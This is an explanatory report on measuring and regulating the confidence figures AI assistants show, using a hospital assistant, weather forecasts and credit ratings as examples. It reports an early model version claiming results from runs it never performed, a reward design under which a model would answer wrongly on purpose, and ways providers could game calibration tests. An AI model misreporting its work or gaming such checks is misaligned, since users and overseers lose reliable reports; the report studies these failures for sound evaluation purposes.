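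Suppose an AI assistant summarizes a patient's record in 20 claims, and each claim is right 95% of the time. Errors often occur together. If the assistant makes mistakes only when it opens the wrong patient's record, and then gets every claim wrong, 95% of its summaries are entirely right. But the same error rate could also mean that every summary contains exactly one error, and then no summary is entirely right. The provider therefore cannot calculate confidence in a whole summary from confidence in its claims alone, and has to measure how often whole summaries are right.

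An average over claims can also hide lower accuracy on the important ones. If a summary has 15 trivial claims that are always right and 5 important ones that are right 80% of the time, the average is 95%. A figure for each claim avoids this problem and suits a doctor who will act on one fact, such as an allergy. Someone who will sign the entire summary, or run a computer program, needs a figure for the whole. A rule could require the figure that matches the expected use, with a label saying what it covers.

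Checking whether a source supports a claim takes less work than checking whether the claim is true, but a supported claim can still be false. The assistant may correctly report that a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy when the patient has none, and such mistaken entries are common. For an assistant that answers questions from records, "the record supports this claim" is a fair event to use, provided that the screen does not present it as "this claim is true". The rule also needs to specify the time the claim refers to, because an answer about the latest kidney test may be right at nine o'clock and wrong by noon, when a new result arrives.

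Although most people ultimately care about harm, it is better to state the probability of error separately and describe the possible consequences in words. If one figure combined them, a small chance of a dangerous error and a large chance of a harmless one could produce the same number, just as the two bonds can have the same expected loss. The doctor also usually knows better than the provider what would happen if the answer were wrong, and a checker can test the chance of error without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

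### Who decides whether an answer was right

Most AI answers can't be checked with an instrument, as a rain forecast can with a rain gauge, so the rule needs a fixed procedure for deciding whether each answer was right. Fire-weather warnings are a useful precedent because they depend on whether vegetation is dry enough to burn dangerously as well as on the weather. Under the National Weather Service's 2009 directive, local land managers decided whether the vegetation was dry enough before a warning went out, and nobody changed that decision when scoring the warning. An office also couldn't score its warnings by asking users whether they felt it had got them right. The procedure was weak where there were no observations, because an experienced forecaster then decided what had happened.

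Moody's has more influence over its own results. Its "impairment" category is broader than default and includes any bond that Moody's itself has downgraded to Ca or C. If investors in a securitised bond later recover everything they were owed, Moody's treats the impairment as never having happened in its studies of ratings performance. There are sensible reasons for both rules, but they allow the firm's own judgments to affect the record that outsiders use to assess it.

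At the hospital, the obvious adjudicators are clinicians who work for neither the provider nor the department that bought the assistant, and who do not see the confidence figure before judging an answer. They will still make mistakes. If they misjudge 3% of answers, a set of answers that is 99% correct will appear about 96% correct, and a perfectly calibrated assistant will look overconfident. Testing very high confidence therefore requires very reliable adjudicators, or a second review of every answer they mark wrong.

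Some answers will remain in dispute. Suppose the assistant gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers, and the adjudicators find 850 right and 50 wrong but cannot agree on the other 100. The result then depends on how the rule treats those 100:

| Treatment of disputed answers | Share counted as right |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 85% |
| Count each as half right | 90% |
| Leave them out | 94% |
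| Count them as right | 95% |

The assistant can look overconfident, perfectly calibrated or underconfident, depending on how disputes are treated. Any of these treatments may be defensible, but the rule has to specify one before the results come in. It could also require the provider to publish the lowest and highest figures, here 85% and 95%, so readers can see how much the disputes affect the result.

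Unanswerable questions need a separate rule. If a record doesn't mention penicillin, the right answer to a question about a penicillin reaction is that the record has no information about it. An assistant that answers "no reaction" should be marked wrong, even if the patient later tolerates the drug, because the doctor would have mistaken a guess for a finding. An assistant should also be marked wrong if it accepts a false premise, for example by giving a date when asked when a patient stopped taking a drug that the patient never took. If the assistant declines to answer, there is no claim to score, but the provider should report how often this happens, since an assistant that declined every hard question would be of little use.

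### Questions that should not get a number

In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that professionals should not express some kinds of uncertainty as percentages. They accept that doctors can often put a number on a diagnosis, such as a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. Their main counterexample is a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret the pattern, whether to ask about abuse directly, and what to write in the record, knowing that disclosure could put the patient in danger.

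More data might not settle these questions, because competent doctors can reasonably interpret the same situation differently, and their profession's standards change. Delacroix and colleagues object that an AI system's percentages come from groups of patients, whereas a doctor treats one person with a particular family and history. They also worry that a system focused on what it can quantify will weaken doctors' ability to notice everything else. They would rather have the assistant suggest, for example, that the doctor allow more time for the patient's own account. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would work out the wording together.

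The objection about groups applies to every probability, including a rain forecast, and is a good reason to state which population a figure comes from. The argument about interpretation is stronger. If no procedure could establish whether "you should ask the patient directly" was right, a figure beside that advice would not refer to any event, and nobody could test it. The fear that numbers will weaken doctors' judgment is plausible, though the paper includes no experiment to support it.

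But the abuse case also contains questions of fact, such as whether the record shows six visits in four months. A doctor deciding whether to raise the subject would want to know how far to trust the assistant's count. A rule can require a probability wherever adjudicators could settle the answer, and require the assistant to mark other answers as matters of judgment, without a probability. Providers would then be tempted to call a hard factual question a matter of judgment to avoid showing a low probability. A regulator could check for this by giving independent reviewers a sample of the answers without probabilities. If the reviewers usually agreed on which answers were right, and could point to the evidence that settled them, those answers should have had probabilities.

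## How AI systems can produce a confidence figure, and how good it is now

Once a rule has defined the event, the provider has to produce a probability for it. An assistant like the hospital's runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The provider can take a confidence figure from the model's calculations, prompt the model to state one, or compare many of the model's answers to the same question. The raw figures are often too high, so the provider usually has to adjust them to match actual results or change how it trains the model.

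### Probabilities of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the provider can get a confidence figure by rescaling the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" to add up to 100%. For a longer answer, the provider combines the probabilities of all the tokens, usually as an average so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

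But the result is the probability of a particular wording, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the assistant gives 55% to "12 March" and 40% to "March 12" as the date of a kidney test. It has given that date 95% in total, but the wording it prints only 55%.

A bigger problem is that many models now reason step by step in writing before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when comparing token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words. They also couldn't get usable token probabilities from some of the commercial models they tested. A hospital that buys an assistant may be unable to use this method unless the provider supplies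 those probabilities.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Anyone can ask any model how confident it is, without access to its internals. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) added to each question a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty.

The number is generated like the rest of the model's text, though, and it reflects human habits such as rounding. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from models trained to reason before answering. The wording of the request also affects the figure, and the deployer's other instructions might too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its recent predecessors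 to contradict its own stated beliefs when instructions pushed it to. That test did not involve confidence figures, but a deployer that wanted higher figures could write instructions to get them. Any test of the figures should therefore use the deployer's actual instructions.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers give the same date, the confidence is 70%. This takes 20 times the computation, and the provider needs a reliable way to tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method catches guesses well, because a model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time. But it misses consistent errors. If the model misreads an abbreviation the same way every time, it will give the same wrong answer 20 times and the confidence will be 100%.

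### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. A developer can run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, save the activations, and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. The developer then trains a small program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations, without changing the model itself.

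A model's activations can contain signs that a claim is invented even when its answer gives none. Anthropic describes a session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second won "in my runs", although it had no way to run them. A tool that translates activations into words described the passage as invented, though the tool can make mistakes.

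A probe needs access to the model's internals and a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. It may also learn patterns that hold only for the kinds of questions it was trained on, so one trained on questions about test dates might fail on questions about drug reactions.

### Recalibration on held-back cases

Recalibration corrects a raw confidence figure by comparing it with how often the answers were right. The provider takes answers already judged right or wrong, which it did not use to build the system, and groups them by raw confidence. Suppose the assistant stated 95% for 500 of these answers, and 400 of them were right. The screen then shows 80% whenever the raw figure is 95%. The provider does the same at other confidence levels, or fits a smooth curve so that nearby figures get similar corrections.

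The method works on a raw figure from any source, so a hospital could use it without the provider's help. But it can't distinguish between answers that have the same raw figure, so it would not help with an assistant that states 95% for everything.

The provider can do better by recalibrating easy and hard questions separately. The easy ones would then show 98% and the hard ones 68%, the useful figures from the first section. The extra resolution comes from the type of question, which the raw figure did not reflect. To do this, the provider needs enough held-back cases of each type and software that can recognise hard questions.

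Recalibration also depends on future cases resembling the held-back ones. A new version of the model, a new style of clinical notes or a new group of users can make the corrections wrong, and anyone reading the screen will be unable to tell.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the hospital assistant has to choose one of 40 billing codes for each patient, and the hospital wants the set to contain the right code at least 90% of the time. The provider takes 999 held-back cases and records the probability the assistant assigned to the right code in each. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds the 900th, which might be 7%. For each new patient, the assistant then lists every code it assigns a probability of at least 7%.

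If the new case is like the old ones, its right code is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, its probability is high enough to put it on the list, which is where the guarantee comes from. The guarantee holds even if the assistant's raw probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the lists longer.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the held-back cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts treating different kinds of patients or doctors send the assistant only their hardest cases.

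The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are easy and their lists contain the right code 98% of the time, the lists for hard cases need to contain it only 58% of the time, since 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The provider can set a separate cut-off for each known type of case, but not for each patient. A doctor who sees a list with only one code might also take that code to be 90% certain, but the guarantee does not apply to one-code lists on their own.

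Free-text answers are harder because there is no fixed list to choose from. The provider can generate many candidate answers and select a set from those, but the set can't contain the right answer if none of the candidates is right.

### Why ordinary training makes models overconfident

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in existing text. At this stage, its token probabilities are generally well calibrated, according to the research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). If a phrase continues in a particular way 70% of the time, the model scores best by giving that continuation a 70% probability.

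Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, which makes its calibration significantly worse. Part of this training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each answer and changes so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the resulting overconfidence to the change of goal from matching frequencies to earning rewards. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time for a certain kind of question. A model that matches frequencies gives A a probability of 70%, but one that maximises its reward should always answer A, so its probability for A rises towards 100% even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

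The way rewards are set can add to the problem. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, who found that such reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A lucky guess also earns as much as a well-founded answer.

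Their experiment supports the argument with a qualification. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, and made some questions uncertain by removing paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands. Training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards reduced this error on the training task from 53 to 37 percentage points, because the model became much more accurate. On other tasks, where its accuracy barely improved, the error rose from 40 to 46 points.

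### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then made the model state a confidence with each answer and changed the reward to include the Brier score:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if wrong − (stated confidence − result)²

An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.25 if the model states 50% confidence, and zero if it states 100%. The model provably maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is *p*, the average reward is *p*², so choosing an answer less likely to be right always lowers the average reward.

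Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%, and it would still look well calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Badly designed rewards reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

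The Brier reward worked well on the task Damani and colleagues trained for. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary rewards, and the calibration error fell to 3 points. The table compares this method with other ways of getting a confidence figure. Its last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

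| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ordinary rewards, asked for its confidence | 37 points | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 36 points | 42 points | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 10 points | 38 points | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 7 points | 24 points | 0.58 |
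| Model trained with the Brier reward | 3 points | 21 points | 0.68 |

Every method either did much worse or stayed poor on tasks it had not been trained for. The lowest error on those tasks was 21 points, which is still too large for a doctor to take the confidence figures literally. Token probabilities also had a large error on the training task, but they ranked the answers there better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.72, so recalibration might turn them into good probabilities with little effort.

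Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found another limit when they tested three small open models. Each stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, though many of its answers were wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it produces, so one that almost never states 20% is almost never rewarded for stating it when it would be right. When they trained one of these models with the Brier reward, its calibration improved but its ranking of answers did not. From an easier to a harder mathematics test, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

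Their remedy is to teach the model to use the full range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning starts. They generate 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target. This improved calibration and ranking with five different training methods, while accuracy stayed similar. The main experiments used a model far smaller than the best commercial ones.

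### How well current models do

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and registered most of their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides errors in both directions, because the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The model also had to state the chance that its guess was within a set number of years of the actual age at death, and the researchers calculated the true chance from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be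 within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true chance did. If a provider cut every figure by nine points, its figures would become more accurate on hard questions and less accurate on easy ones.

The reasoning models did much better on the life-expectancy questions, with a correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. This seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning harms calibration, since developers use a lot of it to train reasoning models. Working through a problem may help a model judge its chances even if the training pushes its confidence up. But the reasoning models were also generally newer and larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning.

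ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, running each model three times. There were 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, and exact words from well-known books. Another 50 were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer also answered all 200, with internet access and one minute for each.

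| | Share right | Brier score | Improvement on base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 28% |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −48% |

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, and that two models beat the human volunteer. Both claims rest on tiny differences. The two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and their lead over the volunteer is 0.002, well within the variation between runs. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so the last column adjusts for this by comparing each score with the base-rate score. The volunteer comes first on that measure, though one person is a weak benchmark for people in general.

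The ranking is clearer at the bottom, where five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence every time. Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, did worse than older ones, so a buyer can't assume an update improves calibration.

The error was much larger on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the other 87, with proofs checked by computer.

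| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but the actual success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, and stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the stated chances implied about 54 solutions.

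Part of the gap probably arises because the model chose problems that looked promising to it. Such a list will include many that look more promising than they are, so the gap might be smaller for problems that somebody else picked. The stated chances still helped somewhat in ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, although this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on shared methods. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17.

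Calibration can also worsen during a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions and then sent messages urging it to change its answers. The model abandoned far more right answers than wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 6 to 26 points for its token probabilities and from 22 to 42 for its stated confidence. A probe trained on such conversations kept the error after the persuasive message to about 2 points. Larger models may resist pressure better, but a doctor who replies "Are you sure? I remember a reaction" applies the same kind of pressure, so the hospital should know how well calibrated the figures remain after such replies.

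Even recent models can give useless confidence figures on unfamiliar tasks. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Without added context, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Across the matching tests, five of the six models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Lee used only three answers and chose ones whose style didn't fit the writer's age, so the result doesn't show how common this failure is.

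System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, would be an obvious place for calibration results. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports a test of factual accuracy on questions in 41 subjects, without web access. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. Under this scoring, a model gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance. The card's section on honesty gives no calibration figure for stated confidence.

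### What a law could demand today

The evidence supports different demands for different tasks:

| Task | What a law could demand | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers from a known source, such as a patient's record | A recalibrated probability beside each answer | Accurate figures for new kinds of question before anyone has checked results on them |
| Choice from a fixed list, such as a billing code | A probability for each option, or a list with a stated coverage rate | The same coverage for every individual patient |
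| Long summaries | A probability for each checkable claim, and the measured share of summaries with no errors | A dependable probability that a particular summary has no errors |
| Long conversations | Test results from after users have challenged the answers | An assumption that figures from single questions still apply |
| Open-ended research | A ranking of tasks, with the record of past successes | A literal chance of success, unless the provider has a record on similar work |

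The law should specify the result and let the provider choose the method, because the best method depends on the task and on who has access to the model. It can reasonably require that the displayed figures score no worse than the base rate, which is the overall share of right answers, would score if shown for every answer. Five models failed a comparable test in *Confidence Bench*, but any provider with a record of results from similar cases can expect to come close to this minimum by displaying the base rate. It would be harder to justify requiring high resolution, which means figures that clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

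Recalibration also requires cooperation between the provider and the deployer. The provider can see token probabilities and activations, while a deployer such as a hospital has the questions its doctors ask and the records needed to check the answers. A law that put the whole duty on the provider would tend to produce figures calibrated to the provider's test questions. The law could instead require the provider to supply an uncorrected confidence figure with every answer, the deployer to supply cases with verified answers for correcting it, and both to repeat the work when the model or its use changes.

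If nobody has checked a system's results on similar tasks, the law could require it to display "no tested confidence figure". That label would have been more accurate than a figure of 62% for the mathematics problems.

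## Testing stated confidence, and how a test can be cheated

To test an AI system's stated confidence, someone has to compare a batch of its confidence figures with the actual outcomes. The arithmetic is easy, but a small or badly chosen batch can make a poor system look good. A provider that knows how the test works can also pass it with figures that are useless to users.

### The reliability table

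The basic tool is a reliability table. The tester draws a sample of answers, and adjudicators mark each one right or wrong. The tester then sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and compares the average figure in each band with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a new version of the hospital assistant uses a wide range of figures, and adjudicators check 1,000 of its answers:

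| Stated confidence | Answers checked | Average stated | Share right | Range to expect if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 400 | 98% | 97.5% | 96.6–99.4% |
| 85–94% | 300 | 90% | 83% | 86.6–93.4% |
| 70–84% | 200 | 78% | 75% | 72.3–83.7% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 52% | 50.4–69.6% |

The last column accounts for chance. The assistant is clearly overconfident in the second band. Its gap in the bottom band is slightly larger, at 8 points, but chance alone could have produced it because that band has only 100 answers.

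The ranges come from the standard error, which is how far a sample's result typically falls from the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for independent answers as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share right and n is the number of answers checked, so halving the range takes four times as many checks. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. At 90% stated confidence, 100 checks give a standard error of 3 percentage points and a range of about ±6, while 1,000 checks give a range of about ±2.

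The formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails for small samples, especially at high confidence. For 100 answers marked 98%, it gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, but no more than 100% of answers can be correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A tester can instead calculate the exact probabilities in any spreadsheet.

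Very large samples have the opposite problem, because they expose errors too small to matter. Bickel and colleagues had about 250,000 next-day rain forecasts from the National Weather Service for the warmer half of the year. Luck could explain the gap between the forecast and how often it rained for only two of the probabilities the Service used, 10% and 90%. Rounding was part of the cause, since a forecast of 40% seemed to cover everything from 40% to 50%. The Weather Channel made a more serious error. When it forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84% of the time. The researchers point out that the difference might matter to an electricity company, though perhaps not to somebody planning a picnic.

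A rule should therefore name a tolerance, such as 3 points, and require a sample large enough to detect a gap of that size. At 90% stated confidence, 400 checks give a margin of error of ±3 points, but a system that is right only 87% of the time would still pass about half the time. Detecting this gap four times in five takes roughly 850 checks at that confidence level alone.

### Rare errors

The number of checks needed rises steeply as the stated confidence approaches 100%. Suppose adjudicators check n answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

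After 300 checks without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy at the same confidence takes 3,000 checks without an error, or about 4,700 in total if one error turns up.

Some published probabilities are too small to test in a reasonable time. Suppose an agency gives each of 1,000 bonds a 1 in 10,000 chance of default within a year. If that is correct, and the defaults are independent, the chance of no defaults is 90%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A year without a default is therefore weak evidence for the agency's figure. Supporting it properly would take 30,000 bonds followed for a year, or 1,000 followed for thirty years, without a default.

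Carey and Hrycay (2001), in *Parameterizing Credit Risk Models With Rating Data*, had this problem with Moody's ratings of US companies from 1982 to 1999. So few companies in the safer grades defaulted within a year that even the 18-year average default rate was probably a noisy estimate. Carey and Hrycay thought precise estimates might require more decades of data than existed.

An AI system has an advantage here because it produces many answers to check. The hospital assistant gives 10,000 a month, and checking 3,000 of them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, which is expensive but possible. If a confidence figure would take more checks than that to verify, a rule could cap the displayed figure at what the completed checks support. An assistant whose top confidence band had passed 300 checks without an error could show "above 99%" but not "99.99%".

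### Errors that arrive together

All these calculations assume that one error does not make another more likely. But errors often share a cause. A recession makes many companies default in the same year, and a faulty update can make an assistant misread every date in a new style of note. A large sample then contains much less information than the same number of independent cases would.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, cites the usual correction from survey research, which divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of answers in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the hospital checks ten answers from each of 100 patients' records and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 1,000 answers are then worth about 270 independent ones, and the range at 90% widens from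 ±2 points to nearly ±4.

Miller found a similar effect in tests of Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points before correction and 1.34 after. The uncorrected figure made the test look three times as precise as it was.

In larger groups, even a weak correlation matters. If the hospital checks 1,000 answers in each of 12 months and ρ within a month is only 0.05, the divisor is about 51, so the 12,000 checks give about as much information as 235 independent ones. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore check a few answers from many different patients, weeks and software versions, rather than many from one week.

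Credit data from a single year can be misleading. Among companies that Moody's rated B, Carey and Hrycay found an average yearly default rate of 6.4%, but the rate for a single year ranged from 1.6% to 15.3%. Across the grades they studied, the default rate in bad years was two to three times the average. They found that for B-rated companies, an analyst would need twelve consecutive years of data for the estimate to fall within a third of the long-run average at least half the time. Two years were enough when the data had to include at least one good year and one bad one. The equivalent for an AI system would be a sample that deliberately includes the weeks after an update or a change in how doctors write notes.

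Bank regulators were slow to find a way to handle this. *Validation of Default Probabilities* quotes US agencies as writing in 2003 that there was no generally agreed test for the accuracy of banks' internal rating systems, although weather forecasters already had established methods. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, proposes correcting the usual test to allow for borrowers who default together and for bad years that follow one another. The weather methods do not solve the problem either. Bickel and colleagues knew that forecasts were not independent but treated them as if they were, because they did not know how strongly the forecasts were related.

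### Reducing the table to one score

Regulators and buyers often want a single number. The most common is expected calibration error, which averages the gaps across the bands, weighting each band by its share of the answers. For the table above, it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.7 points.

The result depends on where the tester draws the bands. Suppose a system states 91% confidence for half of its answers and gets 99% of them right, then states 99% confidence for the other half and gets 91% right. In a single band from 90% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the error is zero. If the tester puts the two confidence levels in separate bands, the error is 8 points.

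Narrow bands can overstate a system's error because each holds fewer answers, which gives chance a larger effect. With 100 answers in a band at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 2.4 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. If the tester splits the same answers into four bands of 25, the average gap doubles to about 4.8 points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) tested four models that classify the sentiment of a text and found that bands of about 20 cases each consistently overstated the error. Ten bands worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two.

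The number of bands matters for AI systems because many of them state only a few different confidence figures. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration error of GPT-5.2 on a large set of exam questions, where most of its stated figures were clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Moving from 10 bands to 20 changed the error by up to about 13% of its value. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a worse case among versions of an image classifier, where the relationship between calibration error and prediction quality reversed between 5 bands and 2,000.

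The number of bands doesn't always change the conclusion. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried five numbers of bands on two language models, and with each number both models were worse calibrated in other languages than in English. A rule should still set the bands, and a minimum number of answers for each band, before the test, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

The Brier score needs no bands, and it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an answer has a chance p of being right but states q, the expected score is:

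p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Brier scores from different tasks can't be compared directly, so the most useful report would include the reliability table, the Brier score, and the Brier score that would result from stating the base rate as the confidence in every one of the same answers.

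### Giving every answer the same figure

The easiest way to pass a calibration test is to state the system's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, like the forecaster who said 30% every morning.

A system can drift towards this without anyone trying to cheat. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 factual and mathematical questions, using small open Qwen2.5 models. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. The last column below compares each Brier score with the base-rate score of 0.202.

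| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | 3.3 points | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe on internal activations | 3.4 points | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 6.8 points | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

The models' own statements have the lowest calibration error and the repeated answers have the highest, but the other columns reverse that order. After recalibration, the stated figures stayed close to the base rate and almost never rose above 50%, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A law that rewarded only low calibration error would push providers towards the least informative of the three methods.

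A calibration measure is "truthful" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) set out to check existing measures systematically for this property. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, write that no known calibration measure had been fully truthful. They prove that, for several common measures, replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

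The reason is that chance has a larger effect in small bands. An honest forecaster spreads its forecasts over many figures, so each band holds few cases and shows a gap by chance. A forecaster who always gives the same figure has one large band, in which the luck averages out. In the paper's extreme example, the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If the tester gives every distinct figure its own band, each band contains a single case that is either right or wrong, so the honest forecaster's measured error is at least 33 points. Someone who always says 50% gets an error close to zero.

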